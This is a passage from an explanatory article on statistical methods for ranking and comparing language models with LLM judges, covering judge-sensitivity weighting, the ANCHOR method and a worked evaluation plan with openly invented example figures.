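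Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain for GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, which was close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. The 11.9% saving in the table above is a factor of only 1.14, but the two studies measured different things. Dorner and colleagues left out ties, combined the experts' votes on each answer by majority, and pooled each model's results against all its opponents. Pooling gives the judge credit for predicting that a strong opponent will probably win, which it doesn't get when the comparison is between two fixed models. A developer testing one new version against one baseline should expect a gain closer to 1.14.

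The maximum gain rises to 2/ε if the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model. This could happen where judging an answer is much easier than writing one, or where there is enough data to train a specialist discriminator. Splitting the test by subject helped little. When Claude judged the slightly weaker GPT-4 on 57 academic subjects, the gain exceeded a factor of two in only six.

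### Combining judges of unequal quality

Developers with many models to rank may have several judges as well, some much better than others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that judge k prefers model i to model j is

σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where s is a model's quality and γₖ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. If two models differ by 0.5, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the better one 73% of the time, and one with γ = 0.1 only 51% of the time. The method estimates all the s and γ values together from the judges' votes, so an insensitive judge has little influence on the ranking.

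Xu and colleagues ranked 20 older Arena models with ten LLM judges. Their ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at a Spearman's ρ of 0.9955, compared with 0.9699 when every judge counted equally. A ρ of 0.9955 is equivalent here to three swaps between neighbouring models. In simulations with equal weighting, the 95% intervals missed the true values more often as the data grew, because they narrowed around biased ratings.

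The method uses no human labels. It assumes that every judge can evaluate every pair of models, that a judge is equally sensitive on all tasks, and that judges' errors are independent once quality and sensitivity are accounted for. The last assumption is hard to accept because most of the judges in *JuStRank* overrated the same chatbot. If nine judges reward long answers and a tenth doesn't, the method estimates a low sensitivity for the tenth and gives it less influence. A high γ shows only that a judge's votes fit the judges' joint ranking, not that the ranking is right. The panel's combined verdict could still serve as ẑ in the control-variates formula, where human labels would correct the judges' shared errors.

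### Rating a new model before people have voted on it

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, use old human votes to correct judges' verdicts on a model that has none. Their method, ANCHOR, assumes that people follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with human ratings θ, and that judge m prefers model i to model j with probability

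σ(cₘ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + hₘ).

Here cₘ is again a sensitivity, this time to differences in *human* ratings. The bias hₘ depends on features of the two answers, such as their length. ANCHOR first estimates the older models' ratings from human votes. It then learns each judge's c and h from that judge's verdicts on the same models. Finally, it finds the rating for the new model that best fits the judges' verdicts on it.

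Suppose a judge prefers the new model to an older one 68% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.75. Suppose also that the judge's known bias towards the new model's longer answers adds 0.3 to the log odds, and that the judge's sensitivity is 1.5. The new model's lead in human rating is then (0.75 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.3, so people should prefer it 57% of the time. The full method also corrects for errors in the estimates of c, h and the older ratings.

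This requires strong assumptions. Human votes must connect all the older models, and each judge must treat the new model exactly as it treated the old ones. The judge's bias must depend only on features that the researchers recorded, and the new model's answers must have features that also occurred among the old answers. A reward model that undervalues an unfamiliar style of reasoning would break these assumptions, and the new verdicts might not reveal the problem. Collecting more verdicts also doesn't remove the need for human votes. In a simulation with 1,000 human votes, raising the number of judge verdicts from 1,000 to 16,000 greatly reduced the uncertainty from the judges but left the uncertainty from the human votes almost unchanged.

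ANCHOR's developers tested it on real data by treating each of 20 models from the early Arena data in turn as new, with its human votes hidden. The typical rating error was 0.182, or about 4.5 points of win rate between evenly matched models, compared with 0.287 from pooling all human and judge votes without correction. On average, ANCHOR placed the held-out model 0.55 ranks from its position in the human ranking, versus 0.85 for the best competing method.

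The intervals were less convincing, as the nominal 95% intervals contained the human-based rating for only 14 of the 20 models. Some misses are expected because that rating is itself uncertain, but six misses suggest the intervals are too narrow. The hidden models also came from the same period as the others, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for a new model much stronger than those used to fit the judges' correction. ANCHOR seems useful for a provisional rating, which a developer should replace once people have voted.

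### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer trial version X to the current chatbot, Y. The developer draws 2,000 prompts at random from recent conversations that users have agreed to share, and removes any that appear in either model's training data. Both models answer the remaining prompts with the settings that users will get.

The developer scores answers with a reward model that is independent of the ones used to build X. Control variates would remove a compromised discriminator's bias from the win rate, but not from the improvement distribution. Before looking at any results, the developer fixes the reward model version, the number of human labels and the decision rule. Here, X replaces Y if the whole 95% interval for X's win rate is above 50%.

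With human labels alone, a margin of error of four points would take about 600 labels. A pilot on 100 randomly chosen prompts gives a correlation of ρ = 0.4, so ρ² is 0.16 and about 530 labels should be enough. But with only 100 labels in the pilot, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55, which means a saving of 4% to 30%. A cautious developer would collect all 600. The pilot labels count towards the total either way.

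The raters see the two answers in random order, without the models' names. They have time to check facts and may declare a tie. A second rater judges 100 of the pairs so that the developer can report how often raters agree, but the estimate uses only the first rater's vote.

These invented results are for 530 labels:

| Estimate of X's win rate | Result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| People, 530 prompts | 53.0% | ±4.2 |
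| Discriminator, 2,000 prompts | 61.0% | ±1.1, ignoring bias |
| Combined | 53.8% | ±4.0 |

The discriminator gave X 60% on the labelled prompts, so the combined estimate with α = 0.8 is 53 − 0.8 × (60 − 61) = 53.8%. X would have been the clear winner on the discriminator's scores alone. The combined interval runs from 49.8% to 57.8%, which includes 50%, so under the rule X does not yet replace Y. Adding labels a few at a time until the interval is entirely above 50% would make a false positive more likely. If the decision is important, the developer should plan a second, larger sample and analyse it separately.

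The developer then examines the median and lowest tenth of the improvement distribution over all 2,000 prompts, and its shape for each kind of request, using bootstrap intervals that keep related prompts together. The human correction applies only to the average win rate, so the quantiles still contain any discriminator bias. People should read the 50 largest losses and the 50 largest gains, but those verdicts must stay out of the win rate because the prompts were not chosen at random. If serious errors matter most, the raters can also mark whether X made one that Y avoided. The developer can then estimate the rate of such errors by replacing z with that label in the same formula.

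The published report should give all three estimates, along with α, ρ, the number of labels and how the developer chose the prompts. It should name the exact versions of X, Y and the reward model, state what is known about any overlap in their training data, and include the instructions to raters. *DualEval* includes accuracy on questions with known answers in its ranking, but this accuracy is easier to interpret as a separate figure. Where privacy allows, the developer should also release the scores and human labels for every prompt, so that others can recalculate the result with another discriminator.
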